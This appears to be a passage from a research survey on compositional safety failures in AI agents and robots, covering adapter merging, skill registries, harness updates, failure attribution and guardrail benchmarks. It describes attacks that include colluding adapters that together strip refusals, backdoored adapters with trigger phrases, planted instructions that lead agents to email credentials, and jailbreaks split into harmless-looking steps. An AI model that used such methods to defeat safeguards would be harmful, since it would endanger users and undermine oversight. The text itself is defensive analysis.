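Whether a model refuses a request depends on its whole network, whose behaviour can change abruptly even when the weights change gradually. In a simplified example, suppose a model refuses a request when an internal score is above zero, and a harmful request normally scores 10. An adapter that lowers the score by 6 leaves it at 4, so the model still refuses. Two such adapters together lower it to −2, so the model complies.

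Ding tested three models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer, according to HarmBench's classifier.

| Model | No adapter | Style adapter | Mathematics adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% |

On AdvBench, another set of requests, the same classifier rated none of the answers harmful with either adapter alone and 80% to 91% of them harmful with both. Ding had trained the adapters on other examples from AdvBench, so the HarmBench rates are probably a better guide to new requests. The rates also depend on the classifier. A different one rated 90.4% of Gemma's HarmBench answers harmful with both adapters, instead of 47.8%.

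To check that merging alone did not cause the harmful answers, Ding combined each colluding adapter with an unrelated coding adapter on Llama 3. The harmful-answer rates were 16.4% and 4.3%, far below the 60.5% for the colluding pair. The coding adapter by itself raised the rate from 5.6% to 16.0%, although nobody had designed it to cause harm. Robot makers may need to worry about such unintended effects more often than collusion, since ordinary adapters are presumably much more common than colluding ones.

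The colluding pair passes the three-part test for compositional risk if the specifications describe only how a model behaves with one adapter. Both adapters then meet the specifications, and the breach disappears when an engineer separates the adapters. The pair fails the test if the specifications also forbid a supplier to train an adapter that undermines another, because both adapters violate that rule. An inspector who receives only one adapter has no practical way to check for such a violation. Ding found that PEFTGuard, a tool for detecting malicious adapters, classified both as benign, but its training data contained no adapters of this kind.

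A single poisoned adapter is a simpler problem because the harm propagates from one compromised component, as in BadVLA. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) considers an attacker who distributes a LoRA adapter with a hidden trigger phrase. An integrator who doesn't know about the trigger loads the adapter into a language model that generates commands for a ROS 2 robot. The robot behaves normally until someone uses the phrase. The model then outputs a malicious command, which ROS 2 carries as designed.

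### Counting risky combinations of skills

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) built SkillReact to measure how often individually safe skills form a risky pair. They downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and used text-matching rules to label each one with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network. They defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, similar to the joint rules in Spera's model. For example, reading files and sending data together count as possible data theft.

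Of these skills, 651 did not contain a forbidden combination on their own. SkillReact flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 pairs they form. This figure mostly reflects how often a file-reading skill is paired with a network skill, and it includes many labelling errors. For example, a skill whose documentation says it needs no API keys may be labelled as handling credentials.

Wang and colleagues therefore audited 200 hits, where a hit is one pair matching one forbidden combination. Two language models assessed the hits, and a person made the final decision. After weighting the results by how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of hits were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). That implies about 14,000 real risks among the 78,878 hits in this one registry. The number of risky pairs is smaller, perhaps 8,600, because one pair can match several combinations.

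These totals depend on very few judgements. Data theft accounts for 43% of all hits, and the auditor upheld only 2 of the 20 examples in that category. Upholding one more would have added nearly 1,700 risks to the total. The auditor also saw the models' verdicts before judging the examples, and never overruled them when they matched.

In this audit, a combination counts as a real risk if someone could plausibly misuse it, whether or not an agent ever does. Wang and colleagues tested what agents would do by asking several models to download a script and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. They then gave six other models the same request while varying the installed skills. The models complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials, compared with 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair of skills and 11 of 18 with a risky pair.

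The risky pair therefore did not make the models more willing to obey. But the request already contained the harmful plan, so this result is weak evidence about compositional risk in ordinary use. A better test would give the agent a normal task and record whether it combined two skills harmfully.

### Testing what agents do with the skills

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) built such a test, SCR-Bench, in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*. They ran agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and counted a failure only when the agent changed something in it. In 150 cases, one skill could find a target, such as a device or an access setting, and another could change it. A trial counted only if the second skill changed the target the first had found.

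With both skills and a neutrally worded task, this happened in 33.6% of trials on average, compared with 0% with only the first skill and 1.4% with only the second. The rate with both skills ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

The benchmark's other two parts provide weaker evidence of compositional risk. In one, harmful installations rose from 1.1% to 83.9% when a security-review skill endorsed a harmful package before the agent decided whether to install it. But a skill that does this has presumably failed its own specification, so the result seems closer to propagation of one component's failure.

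In the other part, agents had to approve or reject risky requests. They approved 15.7% after reading unrelated background, 27.0% after reading relevant background, and 34.0% after another skill had given strongly worded advice. None of this material authorised anything, so the agents made the same kind of mistake as the robot that unlocked the door for a visitor. But the rise from 15.7% to 27.0% did not require a second skill, so only the further rise to 34.0% could come from combining skills.

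*CompoSkill* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents under attack. Its benchmark, CompoSkill-Bench, has 380 professional tasks in three versions each, for a total of 1,140 records. One version is clean, and the other two contain planted instructions that the agent reads while working. These instructions either name the skills to use or describe only the steps. In one example, the agent uses three skills to read a configuration file containing database passwords, turn it into an audit report, and email the report to the attacker.

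The researchers used a language model to judge whether each attack succeeded and checked the results by hand. When the instructions named no skills, the overall success rate ranged from 12.1% to 45.8%, depending on the model and the agent software. None of the three versions removes one of the skills while keeping the planted instructions, so these rates do not show how much of the harm depends on combining the skills. The control by Wang and colleagues suggests that this could matter a lot.

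In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested unmodified public skills with prompts that described only a harmless task. Random pairs of skills produced the harmful outcome they were looking for in 3.1% of cases. Pairs chosen for their complementary abilities did so in 17.0%, although about 98% of the chosen skills had passed scanners that inspect one skill at a time.

| Study | What counts as a risk | What the rate is a share of | Result |
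|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A plausible misuse of combined capabilities | Flagged hits | 18.2% |
| Xie and colleagues | A harmful change to the target that the first skill found | Sandbox trials built around a possible harmful path | 33.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | A harmful result after planted instructions | Tasks under attack | 12.1–45.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | A particular harmful outcome in a sandbox | Random pairs; chosen pairs | 3.1%; 17.0% |

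These rates can't be ranked against each other. Wang and colleagues started with cases flagged by a deliberately over-sensitive scanner and did not require an agent to do anything. Xie and colleagues required an actual change, but built every case so that a harmful path existed. The planted instructions in CompoSkill-Bench push the agent towards the harm, while the prompts used by Zhou and colleagues do not. None of the rates measures how likely a typical owner's set of skills is to cause harm, which would also depend on which skills people install together and what they ask for.

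### Approved updates that fail together

The cleanest evidence comes from agents that update their own software. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the "harness", which consists of the memory, prompts, skills and tools around a language model. Some agents revise these parts after each task, and developers may check each revision separately.

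In the paper's illustration, members of an authorised group may use any bank account on a list. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a bank account to the list. Neither update alone gives Bob access to that account, but the two together do, although nobody decided he should have it. A home robot could fail in the same way if one update added the cleaner to a list of trusted helpers and another added the medicine cabinet to the things helpers may ask the robot to open.

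Zhang and colleagues used updates from existing self-improvement methods, with no attacker. They counted a pair of updates only if the agent was safe and did its job both before the updates and with each one alone. Of 1,411 such pairs across three benchmarks, 43 were unsafe together. The rate varied from 1.5% on the largest benchmark to 18.2% on the smallest, which had only 11 eligible pairs. All the experiments used one model, Qwen3-32B, so the rates may differ for other agents.

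This design matches the three-part test almost exactly. The researchers also found 18 failures among 716 groups of three updates in which each update alone and each pair had been safe.

### Why nobody can test every combination

A registry with 100 modules contains

$$\binom{100}{2} = 4{,}950 \text{ pairs} \quad\text{and}\quad \binom{100}{3} = 161{,}700 \text{ triples}.$$

If a robot needed 10 minutes to test each combination, the pairs would take 825 hours and the triples about three years of continuous work. Ding considers a repository of 10,000 adapters, which would have almost 50 million pairs.

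In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, attacks through chains of three skills succeeded 55.4% of the time, compared with 35.2% for chains of two. The rate fell to 21.8% for chains of six, probably because each extra step gave the agent another chance to fail.

An individual owner has far fewer combinations to check than the registry does. Adding one module to a robot that already has 20 creates 20 new pairs and 190 new triples. If the dangerous combinations are already written as rules, one closure computation on the installed set will check all of them, however many modules each involves. Engineers who have to test combinations by running the robot can use covering arrays to reduce the number of tests, but no such reduced set tests every possible interaction.

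### Checking before, during and after installation

Install-time scanning takes less compute than the other defences. Wang and colleagues' checker adds up the capabilities of the installed skills and blocks a new skill that would complete a critical forbidden combination. The check takes less than a millisecond. But if its warnings were only as accurate as the audited hits, about four in five would be false, and many owners would learn to ignore them.

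*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) reduces false alarms by looking for an actual connection between skills. For example, a backup skill might copy passwords and private keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill might upload recent files from that folder to a public website. The scanner records which skill writes to the folder and which reads from it, then traces where the contents go. It also uses a language model to look for connections that exist only in the written instructions.

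On 1,325 sets of skills from SCR-Bench, the scanner found 99.6% of the risky sets, and 98.7% of its warnings were correct. The scanner specifically looks for several of the hand-offs that SCR-Bench tests, such as a target passed from one skill to another, so it may do less well on other kinds of interaction. In a separate analysis, the rules alone, without the language model, found only 146 of 267 risky sets but raised no false alarms.

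The scanner found only two risky combinations among 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, and the researchers confirmed both with working attacks. Wang and colleagues estimated far more risks for ClawHub, at 14,000. The studies used different collections and different standards of evidence, and a traceable connection is much rarer than a pair of capabilities that someone could misuse.

Path-level testing, as in SCR-Bench, shows what an agent does with a combination of skills. Its main weakness is that the results apply only to the model tested. An owner who tested a set of skills with Claude Opus 4.5 and then switched to DeepSeek-V4 could not rely on the earlier result. Tests also miss any path that the chosen tasks do not trigger.

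Runtime monitoring can catch some of those paths when they first occur. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that keeps a map of groups of updates that might interact. When all the updates in a group contribute to the same decision, the monitor checks the resulting action before the agent carries it out. This reduced the 43 pairwise failures to 3, while checking every action reduced them to 1. The monitor checked only 20% to 34% of actions, but it can miss interactions that are not on its map.

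It also added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking everything. A robot could probably spare 20 seconds while planning how to clear a table, but not while deciding whether to let go of a slipping pan, so fast physical limits would still have to run separately.

Capability isolation restricts what modules can share. Wang and colleagues suggest asking the user before data from a file-reading skill reaches an unrelated network skill, or attaching permissions to the data itself. For example, a floor plan could be tagged with a rule that it must not leave the house. The network module would then be unable to send it, even if other modules had handled it first, and the engineer would not need to predict which ones. But isolation also blocks useful combinations, so an owner who wants to send the plan to a builder has to approve an exception.

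AEROS provides some isolation by giving each module its own permissions. But all its modules serve one agent with the same memory and world model, so information from one module can still influence how the agent uses another. Adapters are even harder to isolate, because merging them leaves no boundary between their weights. An operator can load one adapter at a time or rerun the refusal tests on the exact merged model the robot will use. Testing that one model is far easier than testing every pair in a repository.

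### What a robot version would have to measure

The agent benchmarks record changes to files, accounts and settings. A robot benchmark would also have to record where objects end up, how hard the robot presses on them, and whether anything remains hot or unstable after the task. In the example of the hob and the towel, the two modules exchange no data and interact only through the objects in the kitchen, so a scanner that follows files and messages would find no connection between them.

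The four-way comparison by Zhang and colleagues would work well here. Researchers could run the same kitchen tasks with the cooking module alone, the cleaning module alone, both, and neither, then measure the temperature of anything left on the hob. They would also have to vary the order and timing, because a towel placed there an hour after cooking may be harmless. They would need to repeat the comparison on different robots, since a gripper that drops towels or a camera that can't see a glass hob could change the result.

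Researchers should run these tests with the robot's usual safeguards on. Otherwise, they might count a dangerous command that the motion controller would have blocked, or miss that a new module had made the controller respond too slowly. A robot version of Ding's experiment would need to record the commands sent to the motors as well as the model's written answers, because a robot can refuse a request in words and still carry it out.

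## Finding which connection failed

A benchmark can show that two modules fail together, but an engineer repairing the robot also needs to know which component or connection caused the failure. Engineers call this attribution. It is fairly easy when one component has broken its specification, but in a compositional failure every component has met its specification.

*DeepInsight II* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that examines the connections between a robot's skills. The researchers work at XPENG Robotics, the robotics arm of a Chinese carmaker. Their test robot greets a visitor and presents a car, and this task has six handoffs, the points where one skill finishes and another takes over.

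### One trace for the whole robot

In this system, all the subsystems write to one trace, so an engineer doesn't first have to work out which entries in separate logs belong to the same event. The trace is append-only, meaning programs can add entries but not change old ones, and each entry's identifier links it to the events that led to it. Emergency stops and human interventions are recorded there too.

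Before testing the whole task, Li and colleagues ran each skill by itself from controlled starting positions. They recorded what each skill needs to start, how it signals that it has finished, and what should be true afterwards. These records resemble assume-guarantee contracts, except that the researchers obtained them by testing the skills.

When an episode fails, the software finds the handoff where the problem began and compares the robot state the modules declared there with one it reconstructs independently. Fixed rules check positions and controller signals, and a multimodal model interprets the scene. Based on the comparison, the software assigns one of five labels, each with its own repair.

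| What the trace shows | Label | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier skill reports success, but its result is wrong | Termination error | Change when the skill counts as finished |
| The earlier skill's result is right, but a starting condition of the next skill does not hold | Handoff-condition violation | Add the missing condition |
| Both skills report success and every recorded condition holds, but the step fails | Contract gap | Record the omitted condition, unless the starting region is too narrow |
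| The handoff is sound, but the next skill fails while running | Skill-internal execution | Improve that skill |
| A condition holds at the start but lapses later, for example because the user walks away | Execution-time invariant lapse | Monitor the condition continuously |

If the evidence is too weak, the software gives no label.

The case of the visitor who told a robot to unlock the back door would be a contract gap. The cloud service and the planner would both report success, and every recorded condition would hold, because nobody had recorded that the speaker must be authorised.

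### Missing conditions and narrow targets

Li and colleagues trace handoff failures to two causes. One is a boundary-definition problem, in which the conditions for finishing one skill don't match those for starting the next. Their navigation skill stops when the robot reaches the right position, but the greeting skill also requires the robot to face the user. In a separate test of this handoff, 8 of 10 attempts failed. The repair is to add the robot's heading to the conditions for finishing navigation.

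In an executability problem, the skills agree about what counts as ready, but the robot cannot reliably reach that state. Suppose the next skill can start only from a region 15 centimetres wide, and the robot's smallest step is 20 centimetres. A robot that stops 2 centimetres short of the region will overshoot it by 3 centimetres with its next step. Adding a condition will not help, because the robot needs a smaller step to land inside the region.

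A region wider than one step always contains a stopping point if the steps are exact. Real steps are inexact, so the region needs extra width to allow for error. The test robot's smallest step was 20 centimetres. The greeting region was 40 centimetres wide, which left 20 to spare. The region for presenting the car was 30 centimetres wide, which left 10, about the size of the robot's movement errors.

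The researchers then counted how often the robot ended up inside each region when they allowed it a few corrective steps.

| Corrective steps allowed | Ready to greet | Ready to present the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 of 20 | 6 of 15 |
| 1 | 16 of 20 | 11 of 15 |
| 5 | 17 of 20 | 13 of 15 |

These figures seem to be weaker evidence for the distinction than Li and colleagues suggest. They say the figures confirm it because one step almost solves the greeting problem while the presentation needs more attempts. But after one step, the rates are 80% for the greeting and 73% for the presentation, a difference that could easily be chance with so few attempts. After five, the presentation's rate is slightly higher. A narrow region therefore seems to slow this handoff rather than prevent it. A region narrower than one step would test the theory better, but neither handoff had one.

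The repair only partly confirms the diagnosis. The researchers retested the robot in simulation and on hardware after adding the heading condition, but they give no success count to compare with the 8 failures in 10. The readiness figures show whether the robot stopped in the right region, not whether the greeting worked. A stronger test would also show that the wrong repair fails.

### Twenty simulated episodes and eight real ones

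In simulation, 10 of 20 complete episodes failed, four of them at the greeting handoff and four at the presentation handoff. In six of the 10 failures, the skills on both sides of the handoff reported success, so their status messages alone would not have revealed the problem.

The software labelled three of the greeting failures as handoff-condition violations and one as a termination error, and three of the presentation failures as contract gaps. The fourth presentation failure also passed the entry check, but the trace showed that the robot failed later, while presenting the car, so the software attributed the failure to that skill. A method that attributed every failure to a handoff would have misclassified this one.

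On the physical robot, the software's labels matched human judgement in two of the three episodes that failed or only partly succeeded. Three cases are too few to estimate an accuracy rate. In one episode, the greeting failed although both skills reported success, and the software flagged a violated condition in a ten-second stretch of the trace.

That episode also shows how a handoff can become less reliable on real hardware. The robot estimates its position from its own movements, and this estimate drifted by 10 to 20 centimetres, enough to use up at least half of the 20-centimetre margin at the greeting handoff. Li and colleagues measured the regions only in simulation, so the real margins may differ further.

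### Rules that assign each failure to one part

Other robotics researchers use simpler methods. In *TiPToP*, Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a robot that moves objects on a table using separate modules for perception, planning and execution. The robot failed in 55 of 173 trials, and they traced each failure to one module: 31 to grasping, 13 to errors in reconstructing object shapes, 6 to the vision-language model, and 5 to the planner.

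This count helps a developer decide what to improve first, but Shen and colleagues' explanation of the grasping failures involves two components. The grasping software selects a grasp that slips or misses, and the execution module never retries because it carries out the whole plan without observing the scene again. Better grasps would prevent these failures, and an execution module that checked the results of its actions could recover from many of them. Some of the 13 shape errors may also involve more than one component. The robot's estimated shapes fill in the hollows of curved objects such as bananas, and the planner relaxes its collision checks so that these enlarged shapes do not block every plan. A collision could depend on both the shape estimate and the relaxed checks.

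In *NovaPlan* (Fu, Nan and colleagues, 2026), a robot generates a video of a human hand doing the task, estimates the depth of the scene, tracks the object, and converts the object's movement into a path for the arm. Under the paper's explicit rule, each failed action counts against the first stage whose output the next stage cannot reliably use. For example, if a distorted depth estimate leads to an unusable track, the failure counts against depth estimation. By this rule, object tracking had the highest failure rate, at 20.0%, followed by depth estimation at 12.9%.

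The rule works well for propagation but less well for compositional failures, because whether an output is usable depends on the receiver. In the gripper example, where the driver reads the planner's newtons as pounds-force, the planner's output is the first that the next stage cannot use correctly. Under the rule, the planner is therefore at fault, even though it behaved as documented. An engineer working backwards from the motors would reach the driver first and might blame it instead.

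*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns each failed episode to the earliest error that the robot did not later correct. Of 81 failures in simulated household tasks, it attributes 43 to manipulation, 21 to navigation and positioning, and 17 to planning. Three reviewers independently chose the same category in 26 of 30 sampled cases. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. On a separate sample with more detailed labels, all three agreed in 24 of 30 cases, with a kappa of 0.79.

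The reviewers' good agreement shows that people can apply the rule consistently. The rule may still miss the cause, because every reviewer had to choose a single category. Eleven of the 21 navigation failures involved an ineffective approach or a poor stopping position. Wang and colleagues describe stopping where the arm cannot easily work as a handoff problem between navigation and manipulation, but their scheme has no category for handoffs.

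A single label can also hide a second fault. After the researchers added tools for planning, memory, positioning and grasping, they reran the same episodes. Of the 38 that had originally failed at planning or navigation, 12 now failed at manipulation.

Another of their calculations may be more useful for detecting compositional failures. The robot's control model completed 80% of individual tasks. If every step of a longer task succeeded independently at that rate, the robot would complete 41% of the longer tasks on average, but it completed 19%. The gap suggests that connecting the steps causes failures that don't appear when each step is tested alone, although some steps may just be harder in the longer tasks.

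In *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to estimate the probability that a failure came from a grasp in the wrong place, an unstable grasp, or the movement afterwards. To create training examples, they keep a grasp fixed and repeat the movement with small variations. If the task usually succeeds with that grasp, they attribute an occasional failure to the movement. If it rarely succeeds and the object slips or drops, they attribute the failure to the grasp.

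Probabilities avoid forcing a choice between parts, but an even split could mean either that it is unclear which part failed or that the failure needed both.

### Swapping parts to measure an interaction

An engineer can separate those two possibilities with a swap test. Suppose a robot receives a new camera driver and a new planner, and then starts failing more often. The engineer runs the same tasks with all four combinations of old and new parts. With invented numbers, the failure rates might be:

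| | Old planner | New planner |
|---|---|---|
| Old camera driver | 2% | 3% |
| New camera driver | 3% | 30% |

Each new part adds 1 percentage point on its own. If the effects simply added up, the robot would fail 4% of the time with both new parts. The rest of the 30% is the interaction:

$$30 - 3 - 3 + 2 = 26 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Scores for individual parts would not reveal the failure. One possible explanation is that the new camera driver delivers images later and the new planner ignores their timestamps. The old planner corrected for delays, and the old driver had almost none, so the robot fails only when the new driver and new planner are used together and something in the scene is moving.

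With 100 trials of each combination, the margin of error on the interaction would be about 11 percentage points, so the engineer could be confident that it was real. If all four failure rates were a hundred times lower, the engineer would need more than 2,000 trials of each combination. The test also needs many more trials when many parts change at once, since five updated parts have 32 combinations. It identifies the pair of parts but not the missing condition, which the engineer still has to find in the trace.

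Xu and colleagues found a large beneficial interaction in a robot controlled by the π0.5 model. They updated its grasping and its later movements, separately and together. Across eight simulated tasks, changing only the movements lowered the average success rate by 25.2 points, and changing only the grasps lowered it by 45.9. Changing both raised it by 5.6 points, about 77 points more than the sum of the separate effects. An engineer who tested each update alone would therefore have rejected both. The new movements presumably suited the new grasps but not the old ones.

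Many robotics papers replace only one module at a time, which cannot measure an interaction directly. Fu and colleagues' results still suggest that one exists. Their robot completed 76.7% of its long tasks. Disabling the fallback to hand tracking reduced this to 46.7%, reusing old video plans reduced it to 43.3%, and disabling recovery reduced it to 50.0%. These losses add up to 90 points, more than the robot had to lose, so some successes probably depended on more than one of the three features. (Each rate comes from only 30 trials.)

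### What changes when someone is attacking

All of these studies concern reliability. The greeting failure is structured like a compositional risk, since each skill works as it should and the problem appears only when the two are combined. But a robot that greets someone while facing the wrong way breaches no security or privacy requirement, and nobody was trying to cause or hide the failure.

Attribution also requires somebody to notice the failure first. A failed greeting is obvious, but when a robot unlocks the door for a visitor, it has completed its task and every module can correctly report success. A security team would therefore first need a way to detect the breach, which these methods do not provide.

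Comparing declared states with reconstructed ones should also help with security. An attacker who controls the navigation program can make it report success, but would also have to falsify whatever else the diagnostic software checks. But on the physical robot, that software relied on module status, controller signals, onboard video and the robot's own position estimate. An attacker with full control of the robot could presumably falsify all of them. Li and colleagues did not test this.

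Accurate logs can also mislead. If an attacker has stolen a node's credentials, the log will list the attacker's messages under that node's name. Gong and colleagues describe an attack on the link between a robot vacuum cleaner and a language model in the cloud, in which the attacker could replace the model's safe replies with unsafe motor commands. The robot's log would then show a dangerous command from the cloud, while the cloud company's log would show a safe one. Investigators could trace the problem to the link only by comparing the two logs, so the robot company and the cloud company would both have to keep and share them.

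Blindfold, another attack that Gong and colleagues review, divides a harmful goal into steps that each seem harmless and adds cover actions to make the sequence look innocent. Software that checks one handoff at a time might find nothing wrong.

Rare triggers are especially hard to find with the swap test. With a poisoned model such as BadVLA, each of the four combinations might fail 2% of the time unless the engineer happened to include the trigger in the test.

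An attacker who knows the attribution rule might choose who gets the blame. For example, if investigators always select the earliest uncorrected error, an attacker could cause a lasting positioning error before the main sabotage. None of these studies tested their methods against such an attacker.

### Evidence after an incident

Investigators usually cannot recreate an incident exactly, so they depend on what the robot and its suppliers recorded. Gong and colleagues list provenance records (which show where each model and program came from), update histories, runtime traces and deployment logs. They warn that these may be incomplete, inaccessible or too private to share. SROS2, for example, kept no logs. Without such evidence, it can be hard to tell which component contributed to the harm or who is legally responsible.

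Tracing a compositional failure requires an update history for the whole robot, but each supplier's records show only its own versions. If five components each update once a month on different days, the robot runs up to 60 new combinations a year. Somebody has to record each combination and keep the old versions so that a swap test can be run later. Even then, the test may be impossible if one component is a cloud service whose provider has already replaced the old model.

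Complete records conflict with privacy, because a full account of what a home robot saw, planned and did is also a detailed record of the household. The robot's heading at the handoff would alone have been enough to explain the greeting failure, but a developer would have logged the heading separately only after realising that it mattered. Video preserves details that nobody thought to log, so it is especially valuable for finding a condition that nobody wrote down.

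Gong and colleagues suggest combining three cryptographic techniques. With a commitment, the robot fixes the contents of a log entry without revealing them. It calculates

$$c = H(m \,\|\, r),$$

where $m$ is the entry, $r$ is a random number, $\|$ joins the two, and $H$ is a hash function. The robot gives $c$ to an outside party and keeps $m$ and $r$. If it later reveals them, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the entry has not changed. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, an outsider could hash "home" and "away" and see which one matched.

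If each entry also includes the previous commitment, investigators can detect a deletion from the middle of the log. Programs can sign their entries as well, which shows whose key produced each one. But neither technique shows that an entry was true when the robot recorded it.

Attestation uses protected hardware to certify which software is running, so it could expose a tampered navigation program. In a compositional failure, however, the robot may be running the right software versions, and attestation would only confirm that.

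A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. A manufacturer might prove that the robot's recorded distance from people never fell below half a metre, without releasing its position log. This protects privacy well when investigators know what to ask, but they won't request a proof about the robot's heading if they don't suspect that it matters.

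Gong and colleagues note that each technique solves only part of the problem and that combining them remains an open question. As a possible compromise, the robot could encrypt its full trace and split the key between the household and an accident investigator. Neither could read the trace alone, but together they could search it for causes that nobody had anticipated. But anyone who obtained a copy of the trace and both halves of the key could read everything the robot had recorded.

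## Testing the assembled robot

Good logs help investigators after a robot has failed. Engineers have to test the assembled robot to find a compositional failure before then, because its components' test scores poorly predict what it will do.

### Errors that disappear and errors that grow

An attack can fool one component most of the time and still not affect the robot. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) was the first study to measure this for attacks that hide objects, such as stop signs or pedestrians, from a self-driving car. It tested three attacks and four object detectors together with the tracking, planning and control software that follows the detectors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) summarises the study as showing that attacks that made the detector miss its target more than 70% of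 the time could still fail to change what the car did.

Object tracking is one reason an attack's score against the detector may not predict its effect on the assembled robot. Suppose a tracker drops a stop sign only after the detector has missed it in ten consecutive frames, and an attack hides the sign in 70% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses the sign in all ten frames of any given run is $0.7^{10}$, or about 2.8%. But an attack with the same score that hides the sign in one unbroken block of 70 frames out of 100 will certainly make the tracker drop it.

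Real driving software also contains rules that a simplified test may leave out. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes an attack that uses small perception errors to make a car mispredict a parked vehicle's movement. Baidu's Apollo does not predict the movement of parked vehicles, so the attack would have no prediction to corrupt.

This protection may not last, because attackers can adapt. The 2023 study later designed an attack that accounts for the rest of the driving software. Attacks on robots that use language models have followed a similar pattern. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) produced robot programs that looked harmful but did no harm, because they called functions that did not exist, contained logic errors, or specified motions the robot could not make.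 The paper's own attack therefore includes a step that checks whether the robot can carry out the program.

Errors can also grow. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical robot whose camera mount shifts after a knock, making an obstacle appear further from the robot's path than it is. The planner then chooses a route that passes too close to the obstacle. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, so the robot can no longer correct the mistake. A test of the planner alone would miss this failure, because it depends on how the planner's route changes what the camera sees.

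Average errors can hide such cases. *System-Level Error Propagation and Tail-Risk Amplification in Reference-Based Robotic Navigation* (2026) found in simulations that a bias from how a sensor was installed led to heavy-tailed errors in the robot's movements, with very large errors more common than a normal distribution would predict. Feng and colleagues also cite work in which manipulated perception scored well on the usual perception measures but still made the planner fail, so good component scores can be as misleading as bad ones.

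### Guardrails tested in a simulated home

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both levels in the same experiment. A guardrail is a program that inspects a robot's instructions, plans or actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The study tested six guardrails on a simulated household robot, using 300 unsafe instructions, 300 safe ones and five jailbreak attacks. It recorded how often each guardrail let an attack through and how often the harm then occurred in the simulator.

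| Guardrail | Attacks let through | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard, checking plans and images | 66.1% | 34.1% |
| RoboGuard | 82.1% | 23.9% |
| MADRA | 22.1% | 13.4% |
| RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% |

These are averages over the five attacks. The planner was GPT-4o, which is now an old model. An engineer who chose by the first column would rank RoboGuard last, even though it prevented more harm than AgentSpec or this version of Llama Guard.

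RoboGuard reduced harm by more than its recorded interventions can explain. It intervened in only 17.9% of attacks. Even if every intervention had prevented a harm, the harm rate should have fallen from 47.7% to no lower than 29.8%, but it fell to 23.9%. The same mismatch occurs under each of the five types of attack, so chance is an unlikely explanation. RoboGuard sends a rejected plan back to the planner to be rewritten, and Wang and colleagues credit this for the low harm rate. The component score may therefore understate RoboGuard's success by counting an attack as let through when RoboGuard rejected the first plan and then accepted a harmless second one.

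RoboSafe looks best in both columns, but it blocked 91% of the safe instructions. With it, the robot completed only 11.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 64.8% without a guardrail, and took about four and a half times as long. AgentSpec, the weakest at preventing harm, hardly affected ordinary work.

### What closed-loop benchmarks vary and measure

In a closed-loop test, the robot's actions change what it senses next. Feng and colleagues describe a gradual move from static tests, which may only ask a language model multiple-choice questions about safety, towards closed-loop tests such as IS-Bench, which examines how an agent responds to hazards that develop as it works.

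The guardrail study is only partly closed-loop. The simulator updates the room after every action, and some guardrails check each action against the current state, but the planner normally plans the whole sequence of actions before the robot moves. The study varies the attack, the guardrail and the planner. Its attacker can change only the wording of an instruction, not the camera image or a message between components. It tests one guardrail at a time, so its results do not show whether one guardrail would catch what another misses. The robot acts through 17 ready-made skills in the household simulator AI2-THOR, so the tests leave out most problems with joints, forces and timing. Where a task has no recorded end state to compare against, GPT-4o judges whether the harm occurred. It also served as a planner and helped write some of the attacks.

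*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths, to different points in the robot stack and measures how much of its normal performance each vision-language-action model keeps. On average, models kept 73.8% when the disturbance was in the environment and 60.8% when it was in the robot's actions. They kept 54% to 56% when it affected vision, language or proprioception (the robot's sense of its own joints and position).

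These averages hide large differences between models. With noisy joint readings, CogACT kept 69.1% of its performance and TBD-VLA kept 70.7%. With no proprioception, CogACT kept 70.9%, but TBD-VLA kept only 37.7%. An integrator who replaced CogACT with TBD-VLA after testing only noisy readings could make the robot much more vulnerable to a disconnected sensor.

*LIBERO-MOR* is useful for finding a weak input, but its profiles score each disturbance separately, so they do not show whether a noisy joint reading and a slightly wrong camera image do more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. The profiles also measure retained performance, so a robot that stops safely and one that knocks over a kettle may both count as failures.

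Feng and colleagues propose a five-grade scale that would separate those two outcomes. Grade S1 is an anomaly in data or a model with no effect on the task, and S2 is a task that goes wrong without unsafe motion. S3 is a limited unintended movement that stays within safe bounds and someone can stop. S4 is a breach of those bounds or a minor injury, and S5 is severe injury or death. They also recommend measuring how long a robot takes to detect a problem and whether it can recover.

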